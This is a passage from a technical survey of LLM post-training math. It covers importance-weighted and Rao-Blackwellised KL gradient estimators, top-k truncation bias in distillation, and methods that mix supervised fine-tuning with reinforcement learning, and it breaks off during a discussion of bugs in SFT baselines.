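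W = π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ|hₜ) / π_old(yₜ|hₜ).

The weight is a product over tokens, so small differences compound. Suppose the old policy gave A a probability of 0.5 at every position and the current one gives it 0.55. Each factor is then 1.1 for an A and 0.9 for a B, and the average of its square is 1.01. Over T tokens the average of W² is 1.01ᵀ, and N weighted rollouts are equivalent to roughly N/1.01ᵀ fresh ones. A batch of 64 is equivalent to about 24 fresh rollouts at 100 tokens, but only 0.003 at 1,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, a typical rollout has a weight of about 0.00004. The average weight is still 1 because extremely rare rollouts have enormous weights, but a real batch would almost never contain one.

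Reinforcement learning code therefore usually weights each token's gradient by that token's own factor, which is always 0.9 or 1.1 in this example. The version of GRPO that Zhang and Ba use also ignores a token once its factor has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours, which means above 1.28 for a positive advantage and below 0.8 for a negative one.

Token-level weights limit the variance but leave a bias, because they correct only for the current token. Each prefix still appears as often as it did under the old policy, and the reward still reflects how the old policy finished the response. For example, suppose the toy policy's probability of starting with B has risen from 0.5 to 0.6 since it generated the batch. Updates to the second token after a B should now make up 60% of the total, but they still make up 50%, because the second token's probabilities have not changed, so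 its weight is 1. An exact next-token KL needs no weight for the current token, as Zhang and Ba point out, but old prefixes bias it in the same way.

### Replacing sampled log-ratios with exact averages

Rao–Blackwellisation replaces a random quantity with its average given some of the information already available, which never increases the variance. Amini and colleagues apply it to each token by holding the prefix fixed and replacing the sampled log-ratio with the exact next-token KL. In the toy example, single-rollout estimates of the total KL range from −1.058 to 1.139 when both log-ratios are sampled. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate is 0.734 when the first token is A and 0.223 when it is B. Both estimators average 0.479, but Rao–Blackwellisation reduces the standard deviation from 0.89 to 0.26.

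Applied to the sequence-level gradient, the technique makes the dense term exact and also replaces every later log-ratio with its exact average before multiplying it by the earlier scores. For pure imitation, the gradient for the toy student's first logit of A becomes much less noisy:

| KL computed exactly for | Average gradient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No tokens | −0.219 | 0.46 |
| The current token | −0.219 | 0.41 |
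| The current and later tokens | −0.219 | 0.13 |

Making only the dense term exact therefore removes little of the noise in this example. With the reward included at λ = ln 9, also making the later costs exact lowers the standard deviation only from 0.57 to 0.42, and most of the remaining noise comes from the reward.

Amini and colleagues tested Rao–Blackwellisation on a small GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts with 4,000 sampled responses each. The KL from the original model was 6.76 nats. Averaged over prompts, Rao–Blackwellisation lowered the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate from 0.16 to 0.11. The k3 formula, applied to whole responses, had a standard deviation of 2.54, because some negative reviews were far more likely under the original model than under the fine-tuned one.

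Eighteen models were trained with each gradient estimator, using values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models with the best reward for their KL, 76% used the Rao–Blackwellised gradient. This gradient adds little arithmetic, since generating a token already requires a score for every word in the vocabulary. Its memory use is a bigger obstacle for large models.

### A baseline for the KL itself

A baseline can also reduce the noise from sampled tokens, as *KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows for token-level distillation. The method keeps the sampled log-ratio but subtracts its average, which is the exact next-token KL at that prefix. This KL does not depend on which token the policy sampled, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged. At the first token of the toy example, the two possible sampled gradients, −0.235 and −0.458, both become the exact value of −0.347.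 The noise vanishes completely only because there are two equally likely tokens, and some would remain with a real vocabulary.

The baseline can be approximate. If the size of the score is treated as unrelated to the log-ratio, a baseline that is off by 10% still achieves about 99% of the possible variance reduction. Oh and colleagues therefore also tried computing the baseline from only the student's 20 most likely tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Errors in this estimate affect the noise in the gradient but not its average.

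In their main experiments, they distilled post-trained models into base models of the same size. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 29.8% | 42.9% | 29.9% |
| Rescaled top-20 KL as the loss | 30.2% | 42.8% | 29.5% |
| Full-vocabulary KL as the loss | 33.0% | 45.1% | 31.8% |
| Sampled token with top-20 baseline | 33.0% | 45.3% | 33.1% |

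The baselines cut the gradient variance by 45% to 74% in the 1.7-billion-parameter runs. They also helped when the teacher was much larger than the student. Distilling a 14-billion-parameter model into a 0.6-billion-parameter one with sampled tokens lowered the student's average score from 12.3% to 11.6%, while distilling with the full-vocabulary baseline raised it to 13.8%. On science questions and instruction following, the full-vocabulary loss scored slightly higher than the baselines.

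### Why plain top-k truncation is biased

Computing the KL over only the k most likely tokens saves a lot of memory, and those tokens usually hold nearly all the probability. However, this truncated KL has a biased gradient when used as a loss, and the kind of bias depends on how the loss treats the probability of the other tokens.

Some methods rescale both distributions so that the probabilities of the top k tokens sum to 1. Suppose the policy and the reference assign the same relative probabilities within this set, but the policy gives the set 90% of its total probability and the reference gives it 60%. The rescaled KL is zero, so the policy receives no gradient, even though the true KL is at least 0.226. Tokens outside the set never receive a gradient under this loss.

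Leaving the probabilities unscaled causes a different problem, which Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ResOPD*, derive. Let p and q be the next-token distributions of the policy and the teacher, and S the set of k tokens. For a token j outside S, the derivative of the truncated KL with respect to its logit is

−pⱼ Σ pᵢ (log pᵢ − log qᵢ + 1), summed over the tokens i in S.

If the two models agree, every log-ratio is zero, but the derivative for each omitted token j is −pⱼ times the total probability of S. Training therefore raises the logits of all the omitted tokens when there should be nothing to correct. This may be why training collapsed quickly when Fu and colleagues removed the rescaling from their method.

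### Repairing the truncation

Zhang and Ba make two corrections to the unscaled version. They subtract a term whose value is zero but whose gradient cancels the unwanted push. They also estimate the missing part of the KL by drawing one extra token from the tail (all tokens outside the top k) and weighting its log-ratio by the tail's total probability. The result has the correct average value and gradient for any k.

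Reusing the rollout token whenever it falls in the tail would also be correct on average, but noisier. If the tail holds 2% of the probability, reuse gives no correction at 98% of positions and a full-sized one at the other 2%, whereas the extra token gives a correction one fiftieth as large at every position. However, using the extra token requires the teacher's probability for a token that is not in the rollout, which may be unavailable if a separate server returns only the top k probabilities and the rollout token's.

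Yang and colleagues designed ResOPD for this restricted setting. They calculate that even when the top k tokens hold 98.4% of the probability, reusing the rollout token produces 460 to 470 full-sized corrections in a 30,000-token response. ResOPD makes these corrections smaller by treating the tail as a single extra token. Each model's total tail probability is one minus the probability it gives the top k tokens, so ResOPD can compute the gradient of the KL over these k + 1 outcomes exactly at every position. When the rollout token falls in the tail, ResOPD adds only the residual, which is the difference between that token's gradient and the gradient from the single-token approximation.

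With τ for the policy's tail probability, the variance at a given prefix is

τ V + τ(1 − τ) ‖m − B‖²,

where V is the variance within the tail, m is the true average gradient of the tail tokens and B is the prediction. Reusing the rollout token without a prediction is the case B = 0. ResOPD has lower variance whenever its prediction is closer to m than zero is, but it does not reduce V.

Yang and colleagues measured the variance exactly by going through every possible next token at fixed prefixes from mathematics problems, with k = 4. They also distilled a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model into a 4-billion-parameter one, which started at an average of 42.9% on four sets of mathematics problems.

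| Method | Variance reduction | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | – | 44.0% |
| Sampled token with top-4 baseline | 8–19% | 48.9% |
| Exact top 4, reused rollout token | 27–56% | 45.7% |
| ResOPD | 53–75% | 50.1% |

ResOPD reduces variance as much as drawing two to four times as many samples of the next token would, but it does not reduce the noise in the reward. ResOPD also had the highest accuracy, but variance does not explain the whole ranking, since the baseline method came second in accuracy with the smallest reduction in variance. The KL over k + 1 outcomes without the residual is biased, yet it reached 48.2%, more than the unbiased method that reused the rollout token. The training rollouts in the main runs left out unlikely tokens, so none of these methods was strictly unbiased in those runs. ResOPD still performed best in a shorter test without that restriction.

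### When removing the bias does not help

Other experiments suggest that removing the bias matters less than the theory implies. In Zhang and Ba's search-engine experiments, forward KL over the top 32 tokens averaged 42.2% without the tail estimate and 42.3% with it. One reason, shown in their simulation, is that the tail estimate adds noise, so the truncated version has a smaller total error until the batch is large enough to average that noise out. The extra term that brought their reverse-KL score level with forward KL has the same gradient as the bias they had removed, so the bias was useful in that case.

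Fu and colleagues compared their rescaled top-32 loss with two versions with a tail correction. When training used mathematics alone, the rescaled loss averaged 41.7% and the corrected ones 41.2% and 38.1%. When training alternated between mathematics and a household simulation, the rescaled loss scored 41.7% on mathematics and the corrected ones 36.2% and 33.7%. But they sampled rollouts only from the most likely 90% of the policy's distribution, so a correction based on the rollout token could not represent the rest of the tail.

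They also report a larger gain from top-k matching than Oh and colleagues do. On mathematics alone, it raised the average from 36.4% to 41.7%. Most of this gain probably came from avoiding a mismatch in how the student and teacher tokenize special markers. Excluding those tokens from the sampled-token loss raised that method's average to 40.7%, while top-k matching with the same exclusion reached 41.5%.

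### The cost of a training step

A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more per parameter for the backward pass that computes the gradient. With a 4-billion-parameter student and a 27-billion-parameter teacher, generating a token takes about 8 billion operations, scoring it with the teacher takes 54 billion, and updating the student takes 24 billion. The teacher accounts for 63% of the arithmetic. If the student's initial checkpoint is the reference instead, scoring takes only 8 billion operations per token.

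Time does not follow the same proportions, because the teacher can score all the tokens of a finished response in parallel, while the student has to generate them one after another. Methods that use the teacher during generation lose much of this advantage. In *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the two models take turns generating a response and checking each other's tokens. When the models ran on separate servers, the whole prefix had to be reprocessed at every check. A shared server that kept both models' intermediate results was 21 times faster at the start of training and 71 times faster at the end.

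Memory depends mainly on how many probabilities the code keeps. Oh and colleagues trained on batches of 64 responses of up to 2,048 tokens, with a vocabulary of about 150,000. A full batch has 131,072 positions and therefore 19.7 billion logits per model. With two bytes for each logit or probability and four for each token number, one model's output takes up:

| Kept at each position | Memory for the batch |
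|---|---|
| Probability of the sampled token | 0.26 MB |
| Top 32 probabilities and their token numbers | 25 MB |
| All 150,000 logits | 39.3 GB |

Keeping the full output of both models would take 78.6 GB, before counting the gradients and the models themselves. Processing a few responses at a time avoids holding all of this at once, since one response needs only about 0.6 GB per model. But if the teacher runs on another machine, the full 39.3 GB still has to be sent over the network at every step. Longer responses produce more data, and a single 30,000-token response with a vocabulary of 250,000 takes 15 GB.

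Oh and colleagues timed their methods on a single graphics processor. With the 4-billion-parameter student, a step with the KL baseline took up to 57.7% less time than one with the full-vocabulary loss. They attribute the difference to the backward pass, which they say covers only the sampled token instead of the whole vocabulary. But the sampled-token loss also produces a gradient for every logit, because raising one token's probability lowers all the others. Some of the saving may therefore come from how the code stores intermediate results, and Oh and colleagues caution that the timings reflect their own implementation.

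## Methods that put demonstrations into the reinforcement learning update

Developers who have demonstrations but no teacher probabilities can still use the forward-KL objective, which adds an SFT term to the reward. Most published methods modify this objective, for example by giving some demonstration tokens more weight than others. Writing SFT as a policy gradient makes these methods easier to compare.

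### SFT as a policy gradient

For a prompt x with a single demonstration y*, SFT moves the policy along ∇log π(y*|x). The same vector can be written as an average over the policy's own responses:

∇log π(y*|x) = E[(1[y = y*] / π(y|x)) ∇log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π(·|x).

The indicator 1[y = y*] is 1 if the policy writes the demonstration and 0 otherwise. The policy writes it with probability π(y*|x), which the denominator cancels. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, read this as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an exact match and a weight of 1/π(y|x). If the demonstration in the toy example is AA, the untrained student writes it a quarter of the time, so the weight is 4. *InfoSFT* (2026) combines the reward and the weight, and treats 1/π(y*|x) as the effective reward.

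The rewriting also works one token at a time, as in *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025). The demonstrated token then earns a reward of 1, weighted by 1/p, where p is the policy's probability for that token. But the prefixes still come from the demonstration. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that averaging over the policy's next tokens does not train the policy on its own trajectories, so the rewriting does not address exposure bias.

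Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's poor generalisation to the weight 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives the demonstrated token, because this weight makes the gradient very large when p is small. SFT changes the token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, which never exceeds 1, so the effect is easy to overstate. At p = 0.001 the weight is 1,000, but the policy would sample the token only about once in 1,000 attempts, which offsets the weight. It is more useful to compare a token with p = 0.001 to one with p = 0.5. SFT pushes the first about twice as hard as the second, while a policy gradient with a reward of 1 and no extra weight would, on average, push the first about 250 times less than the second.

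### Reweighting the demonstration's tokens

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), the remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, multiplies each token's loss by the token's own probability:

L(DFT) = −E[Σₜ sg(pₜ) log pₜ],

where sg again tells the software to treat a quantity as a constant. The change in the demonstrated token's logit becomes proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and vanishes at both ends.

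The derivation of DFT supports weighting the loss by the probability of the whole response, but the version that worked weights each token's loss by that token's probability. A response of 1,000 tokens with p = 0.9 each has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so whole-response weighting would make the loss too small for the model to learn from. Experiments compared both versions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 100,000 mathematics solutions for training and five test sets. The base model averaged 15.9%, whole-response weighting 15.8%, ordinary SFT 18.0% and token-level DFT 31.6%.

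DFT did worse on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) explains this by deriving the target next-token distribution for each loss. When p is close to 1, DFT's target is the demonstrated token, as in SFT. When p is close to 0, its target is the model's current distribution, so there is nothing to learn. DFT therefore mostly strengthens what the model partly knows, which suits a model already trained heavily on mathematics but not one that lacks the facts.

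*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) reweights whole demonstrations instead of tokens. The weight is one minus the model's current success rate on the question, so a question the model solves seven times in eight gets an eighth of the normal weight. Spending less effort on questions the model can already solve is sensible, but it changes the training objective. The paper presents the success rate as a variance-reducing baseline, but subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only when the responses come from the policy, and here they are demonstrations.

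### The unified estimator and the question of conflict

Lv and colleagues, who wrote down the forward-KL objective and concluded that its two terms do not conflict, also offer a common formula for the gradients of SFT and reinforcement learning:

gradient = mask × (1/q) × Â × ∇π

The mask is 0 for updates that would move a probability too far, which switches them off as clipping does in PPO, and 1 otherwise. The advantage Â measures how good the response was, and ∇π is the gradient of the response's probability. The denominator, q, is a probability that Lv and colleagues call the reference policy, but it is unrelated to the reference model in a KL penalty.

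| Data | Mask | Denominator q | Advantage Â |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, in SFT | none | current policy | 1 |
| Rollouts, in GRPO | clipping | policy that generated them | reward relative to the group |
| Demonstrations placed in a rollout group | none | 1 | reward relative to the group |

In the first row, ∇π divided by π is ∇log π, the usual SFT gradient. In the last row, nobody knows the probability that the demonstration's author gave each token, so developers set it to 1. The gradient is then Â p ∇log π, which is the DFT gradient multiplied by an advantage. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that this choice introduces a large bias.

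The formula is useful for cataloguing methods, but it does not show whether imitation and reward conflict. When the responses come from the policy, the advantage for the whole forward-KL objective is r + μ d/π. For the untrained toy student, with the teacher as the source of demonstrations and μ = 1, the advantage is 2.88 for AA, 0.32 for AB, 0.40 for BA and 1.40 for BB. AA never earns a reward, yet its advantage is about twice that of BB, the only rewarded response. The imitation and reward gradients can also oppose each other throughout training. Their sum is zero at an optimum of the combined objective, so they must be equal and opposite there unless both are zero.

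In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) show that simply adding an SFT loss to the reinforcement learning loss can lower accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and averaged its accuracy over six test sets. Reinforcement learning alone reached 45.5%, SFT alone 44.1%, and reinforcement learning with an added SFT loss only 40.1%. Later papers that reprint these figures do not add independent evidence. A different weight on the SFT loss might have worked better, and the experiment does not show whether the two gradients conflicted or one was too large.

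### Demonstrations in the rollout group

Yan and colleagues' method, LUFFY, puts a demonstration into the GRPO group as if the model had written it. Each group of eight contains seven rollouts and one solution by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. About 45,000 training problems remained after a filter removed incorrect and very long solutions.

The advantages leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If k of the seven rollouts are correct, the demonstration's advantage is

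1 − (k + 1)/8 = (7 − k)/8.

When every rollout fails, the group still provides a gradient, because the demonstration has an advantage of 0.875 and each rollout has an advantage of −0.125. When every rollout succeeds, all eight advantages are zero and the model stops imitating. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* weights the demonstration by one minus the success rate, and the demonstration's advantage here is 7/8 of that weight.

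Yan and colleagues set the denominator to 1, partly because DeepSeek-R1 and the model in training split text into tokens differently. As in DFT, unlikely tokens therefore have almost no effect on the update. The model learned mainly the parts of each solution that it would have written anyway, and its output became nearly deterministic much faster than under plain reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off and ended close to that of plain reinforcement learning.

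The remedy is a shaping function, which replaces p in the objective with

f(p) = p / (p + γ), with γ = 0.1.

The change in the token's logit becomes proportional to γp(1 − p)/(p + γ)², which peaks at p = 0.08 instead of 0.5. This γ is unrelated to the discount on later KL costs. With shaping, the output stayed more varied than under plain reinforcement learning, and accuracy kept rising. LUFFY also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a hard set of problems where the reward under plain reinforcement learning collapsed to zero.

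Yan and colleagues prove that the importance-weighted updates converge to a point where the gradient is zero if the probability ratios stay within fixed bounds. When the denominator is fixed at 1, however, the ratio no longer corrects for where the text came from, so that point may not maximise the expected reward.

The value of γ needs some tuning. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 when rerunning LUFFY for comparison, and chose 0.1. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) raised it to 0.2 to stabilise training on programming problems. *MOER* also traced a separate instability to missing clipping. LUFFY's published formula clips the probability ratios of ordinary rollouts, but *MOER* reports that the method runs without this clipping. With four updates per batch of rollouts, LUFFY collapsed midway through training, while *MOER*'s own method, which does clip, remained stable.

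### Summing weighted losses

Other methods keep the two losses separate and control their sizes. CHORD, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GAC*, minimises

L = (1 − s) L(GRPO) + s L(SFT, weighted), with token weight p(1 − p).

The global weight s is SFT's share of the mixture, so it corresponds to μ = s/(1 − s). It falls during training, which shifts the emphasis from imitation to reward. The token weight reduces the loss on tokens whose probability p under the model is very low, as DFT does, and also on tokens whose p is already high. With this weight, the change in the demonstrated token's logit is proportional to p(1 − p)².

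| Probability of demonstrated token | SFT | DFT, or LUFFY without shaping | LUFFY | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

These values leave out the advantage and the global weight. LUFFY's update for a very unlikely token is ten times as large as DFT's, but only a hundredth as large as SFT's. None of the three modified losses would quickly teach a model to predict a token that it almost never predicts.

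SRFT both places demonstrations in the rollout group, with the denominator set to 1, and adds an SFT loss. According to Zhong and colleagues, it adjusts the weights of its losses using entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy reflects how uncertain the model is, but not whether its predictions are right.

Zhong and colleagues compared some of these token weights inside a single training method, which removes most other differences. Training with their own loss gave an average score of 49.1% on mathematics, compared with 48.9% for CHORD's loss and 48.2% for LUFFY's. On general reasoning questions, their loss beat CHORD's by a wider margin, 59.0% to 56.5%. The small spread in mathematics suggests that limiting the weight in some way may matter more there than its exact shape.

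### Alternating the updates

ReLIFT alternates between reinforcement learning and SFT instead of summing their losses. During reinforcement learning, it collects the questions on which the model does badly, and it periodically applies SFT to demonstrations for those questions. The additional entropy term in the SFT loss has a weight of only 0.0001, so the loss is practically ordinary SFT and unlikely tokens get the full update.

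ReLIFT never combines the SFT and reinforcement learning gradients in one step, but an SFT step can still undo what the previous reinforcement learning steps achieved, because both change the same parameters. It also adds new settings, such as how many questions to collect before an SFT step. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods, reports that ReLIFT performed slightly worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and suggests that interleaving may need more careful tuning.

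### Completing a demonstration's prefix

A demonstration can also supply the first part of a solution, which the model then completes. This makes a correct answer more likely while still leaving the model part of the problem to solve.

Huang and colleagues propose Prefix-RFT, in which one rollout in each group starts from such a prefix. The full text, including the prefix, gets an advantage from its final reward. Prefix-RFT uses the ordinary PPO ratio between the current policy and the one at the start of the batch, whereas LUFFY sets the demonstration's probability to 1. The PPO ratio is 1 at the first update, so each prefix token that is trained gets the SFT gradient multiplied by the advantage.

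With a group of eight, the outcome of the completion determines what happens to the prefix:

- If the completion succeeds and the seven ordinary rollouts fail, its advantage is 0.875, and the model learns both the prefix and the continuation.
- If all eight fail, the advantages are zero and the demonstration has no effect.
- If the completion fails while three ordinary rollouts succeed, its advantage is −0.375, and the update makes the trained prefix tokens less likely, even though they come from a correct solution.

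The ratio does not shrink the updates for unlikely tokens, so the demonstration's gradient could overwhelm that of the rollouts. Prefix-RFT therefore trains on only the prefix tokens where the model's entropy is highest (the top 20%, according to Zhong and colleagues). Huang and colleagues reason that the model already agrees with most of the low-entropy tokens, and that training on those it confidently disagrees with would abruptly overwrite its predictions.

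Prefix-RFT varies the length of the prefix over training. It draws the length, as a fraction of the solution, from a range whose lower limit starts near the upper limit and falls almost to zero along a cosine curve, so prefixes are long at first and vary more in length later. If the length were always uniformly random, a token 90% of the way through a solution would appear in the prefix only 10% of the time, and the model would seldom be trained on the ends of demonstrated solutions.

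UFT also gives the model a prefix that shrinks during training, but it applies an SFT loss with a small fixed weight to the prefix and a reinforcement learning loss to the continuation. The SFT loss therefore always pushes up the probability of the prefix tokens, even if the continuation fails.

MOER, from Zhong and colleagues, is designed never to train on a failed completion. It gives the model a prefix of a demonstration and checks the completed answer. If the answer is wrong, MOER replaces the completion with the full demonstration, which requires no extra generation. The prefix covers the demonstration's entire reasoning for the first 50 training steps, then shrinks along a cosine curve to 10%. These rollbacks raise the effective share of demonstration text above the scheduled prefix length. For instance, with half-length prefixes and 40% of completions failing, the share averages 0.6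 × 50% + 0.4 × 100% = 70%.

MOER treats the model's successful completions as off-policy, even though the model wrote them. The prefix leads the model into states that it would rarely reach alone, and keeping only the successes biases the sample further. Both the prefix and the completion therefore get the loss

−A · p / max(sg(p), 0.1),

where A is the advantage. When p is above 0.1, the gradient is that of SFT multiplied by A, and below 0.1 it shrinks in proportion to p. A global weight of 0.2 then reduces the whole term for the main model. The loss comes from TRAPO, an earlier method that lengthens or shortens the prefix according to how much it improves the reward.

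Removing the rollback made training collapse. Treating completions as on-policy lowered average accuracy only from 49.1% to 48.9%, but responses grew excessively long late in training. Zhong and colleagues also reran Prefix-RFT and found that it behaved much like plain GRPO, which they attributed to failed completions. But their rerun scored 44.3%, while Huang and colleagues reported 51.8% with the same base model and training data, so the rerun may not have reproduced the original method faithfully.

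### HPT: choosing between SFT and reinforcement learning for each question

Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), the algorithm that Lv and colleagues built on their unified estimator, makes the choice separately for each question. It needs a demonstration for every question and a program that checks answers. At each training step:

1. The current policy writes eight rollouts for the question.
2. The checker gives each rollout 1 or 0, and the average is the success rate P.
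3. If P is at or below a threshold, the loss for this question is the SFT loss on the demonstration, and the rollouts are not used for training.
4. If P is above the threshold, the loss is a clipped GRPO-style loss on the eight rollouts, and the demonstration is not used.
5. The optimiser updates the policy on the resulting losses.

The threshold is 0 for Qwen models and 2/8 for Llama.

If the threshold is 0 and the model fails a hard question eight times, P is 0, so HPT trains on the demonstration with ordinary SFT. If one of the eight rollouts succeeds when the question comes up again, P is 1/8 and HPT switches to reinforcement learning. Before any division by the standard deviation, the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. From then on, the model builds on its own solution, which may differ from the demonstration, unless it fails all eight attempts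 again.

On an easy question, the model might succeed in six of eight rollouts. P is then 6/8, so each success has an advantage of 0.25 and each failure −0.75, and the demonstration is not used. Once all eight rollouts succeed, the question no longer contributes to training.

With a threshold of 0, HPT switches to SFT for a question exactly when every rollout has failed, a case in which reinforcement learning would have no gradient. It never sums the two losses for a single question, although different questions in a batch can still push shared parameters in different directions. HPT's success is therefore weak evidence that the two signals can be summed without conflict.

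A higher threshold loses this property, because at 2/8 HPT discards some groups of rollouts that contain both successes and failures and imitates the demonstration instead. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average over six mathematics benchmarks was 41.9% with a threshold of 0, 38.7% with 1/8 and 39.0% with 2/8. Lv and colleagues still chose 2/8 for Llama, which starts out much weaker on these problems and probably needs more imitation.

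Replacing the SFT loss with a LUFFY-style loss on the demonstrations lowered HPT's average from 41.9% to 38.1%. This seems to contradict the case for DFT, because plain SFT, which pushes unlikely tokens hardest, did better. One possible reason is that HPT uses demonstrations only for questions that the model cannot solve. The step the model is missing probably involves low-probability tokens, so a loss that gives those tokens less weight would weaken training on the step the model most needs to learn.

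HPT's switch between the two losses is noisy because it relies on eight samples. A model that solves a question 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts, so the same question can move back and forth between the losses. LUFFY's weight of (7 − k)/8 changes more gradually. HPT also needs eight rollouts before the switch can select SFT, so a question that uses the demonstration takes as much generation compute as one that doesn't.

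### Setting the weight over training

A fixed weight is the simplest choice, and it is easy to interpret because a constant μ defines one forward-KL objective with one optimum. UFT uses a small fixed weight on its prefixes. But a fixed weight keeps pushing the policy toward the demonstrations after the policy has learned what it can from them.

Schedules such as CHORD's reduce the demonstration weight μ as training goes on. If μ falls to zero, the final objective is reward alone, and the demonstrations affect only the path of training. The shrinking prefixes in UFT and MOER work similarly. But a schedule has to be set before anyone knows how quickly the model will learn, and it treats all questions alike. HPT avoids both problems by adjusting to how well the model does on each question. In its runs, the share of demonstrations started high and settled at a small but nonzero level, and the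 1.5-billion-parameter model used them for longer than the 7-billion-parameter one.

GAC, the method of Hu and colleagues, instead adjusts the weight to the noise in the two gradients. Let g_S and g_R be the true SFT and reinforcement learning gradients, with independent noise of variance σ_S² and σ_R² in their estimates. The user would like the mixture a·g_S + (1 − a)·g_R, where a is a preferred share for SFT. If the actual share is s, the expected squared error is

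(s − a)² D + s² σ_S² + (1 − s)² σ_R², with D = ‖g_S − g_R‖².

The first term is the cost of departing from the preferred mixture, and the others are the noise from each source. Setting the derivative to zero gives

s* = (a D + σ_R²) / (D + σ_S² + σ_R²).

With a = 0.5, D = 1, σ_S² = 1 and σ_R² = 4, the best share for SFT is 4.5/6 = 0.75, because the reinforcement learning gradient is noisier. If σ_R² falls to 1, the share falls to 0.5. If σ_R² stays at 4 but D rises to 20, the share is 14/25 = 0.56, which is closer to the preferred value.

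The formula accounts for how reliable the gradients are, but usefulness enters only through the choice of a. Demonstrations that consistently pull in the wrong direction produce a precise gradient, so the formula gives them more weight. Disagreement between the gradients does not penalise SFT either, since it only moves the share towards a, which GAC adjusts according to how far the policy has drifted in KL.

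Measuring these quantities directly would take a lot of computation, so GAC uses the spread of the advantages in place of σ_R², the spread of the demonstrations' average log-likelihoods in place of σ_S², and the mismatch between the two losses' token weights in place of D. At sampled checkpoints, the proxies' correlations with the true quantities were 0.82, 0.76 and 0.84, respectively.

The first substitute may reduce SFT's share when the model most needs demonstrations. If GRPO divides advantages by each group's standard deviation, the resulting advantages have a standard deviation of 1 in every group with mixed outcomes and 0 in every group where all responses fail. A batch made up mostly of failed groups would then appear to have almost no noise, so the formula would give SFT less weight.

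Before applying the formula's output, GAC smooths it over time, averages it with a preset cosine schedule and limits each change to 0.01. In Hu and colleagues' runs, SFT's share began near 0.85 and ended near 0.15, which corresponds to μ falling from about 5.7 to 0.18.

The GAC experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and three random seeds. On AMC, a set of competition problems, CHORD reached 62.5%, HPT 63.4% and GAC 67.2%. GAC also uses CHORD's token weight, which contributed 1.4 points of its score. The controller combines several parts, so the comparison with HPT does not show how much the noise estimates contribute. A more direct test replaced individual estimates with constant, shuffled or random values and kept the rest of the controller. Accuracy fell by 1.7 to 2.4 points, so the estimates appear to account for a good part of the gain, at least on this set of problems.

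## Mixing in one stage compared with imitation first

Several of the 2025 papers on mixed-policy methods reported that a single combined stage works better than the usual two-stage pipeline of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Lv and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using HPT, which chooses between SFT and reinforcement learning for each question:

| Method | Mathematics (six sets) | Science (two sets) |
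|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| GRPO | 43.1% | 58.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5% | 49.3% |
| SRFT | 44.2% | 58.7% |
| LUFFY | 49.8% | 60.1% |
| HPT | 52.7% | 62.3% |

HPT beat the two-stage pipeline by 6.2 points in mathematics and by 13.0 points on the science sets, ARC-Challenge (school level) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate level). Lv and colleagues concluded that simply running one stage after the other is not the most effective strategy, and noted that it takes more compute. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the pipeline to compare its progress on individual questions with HPT's, but they reported no benchmark scores for the pipeline on that model or on Llama. They took Llama's SFT score from the LUFFY paper.

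### Two bugs in the SFT baselines

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of the reported advantage of mixed-policy methods to faulty baselines. They found two software bugs that had lowered SFT scores without producing an error message.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that helps large models fit into memory. When a batch is too large to process at once, training code splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before each update. DeepSpeed can save more memory by running the optimiser on the main processor, which requires copying the gradients there. From September 2024, the code copied them only after the first micro-batch, so the optimiser never received the gradients from the others. With four micro-batches per update, three quarters of the demonstrations in each pass would have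 had no effect, and three passes would have given the model less than one pass's worth of gradients.

The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, the framework used for LUFFY's SFT baseline, averaged the loss. Every response token in a batch should have the same weight, but OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages. If one mini-batch has 1,000 response tokens and another has 9,000, each token in the first counts nine times as much as one in the second.

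Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each bug fixed in turn, using three random seeds. The scores below are averages over five mathematics sets and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge:

| SFT run | Average |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3% |
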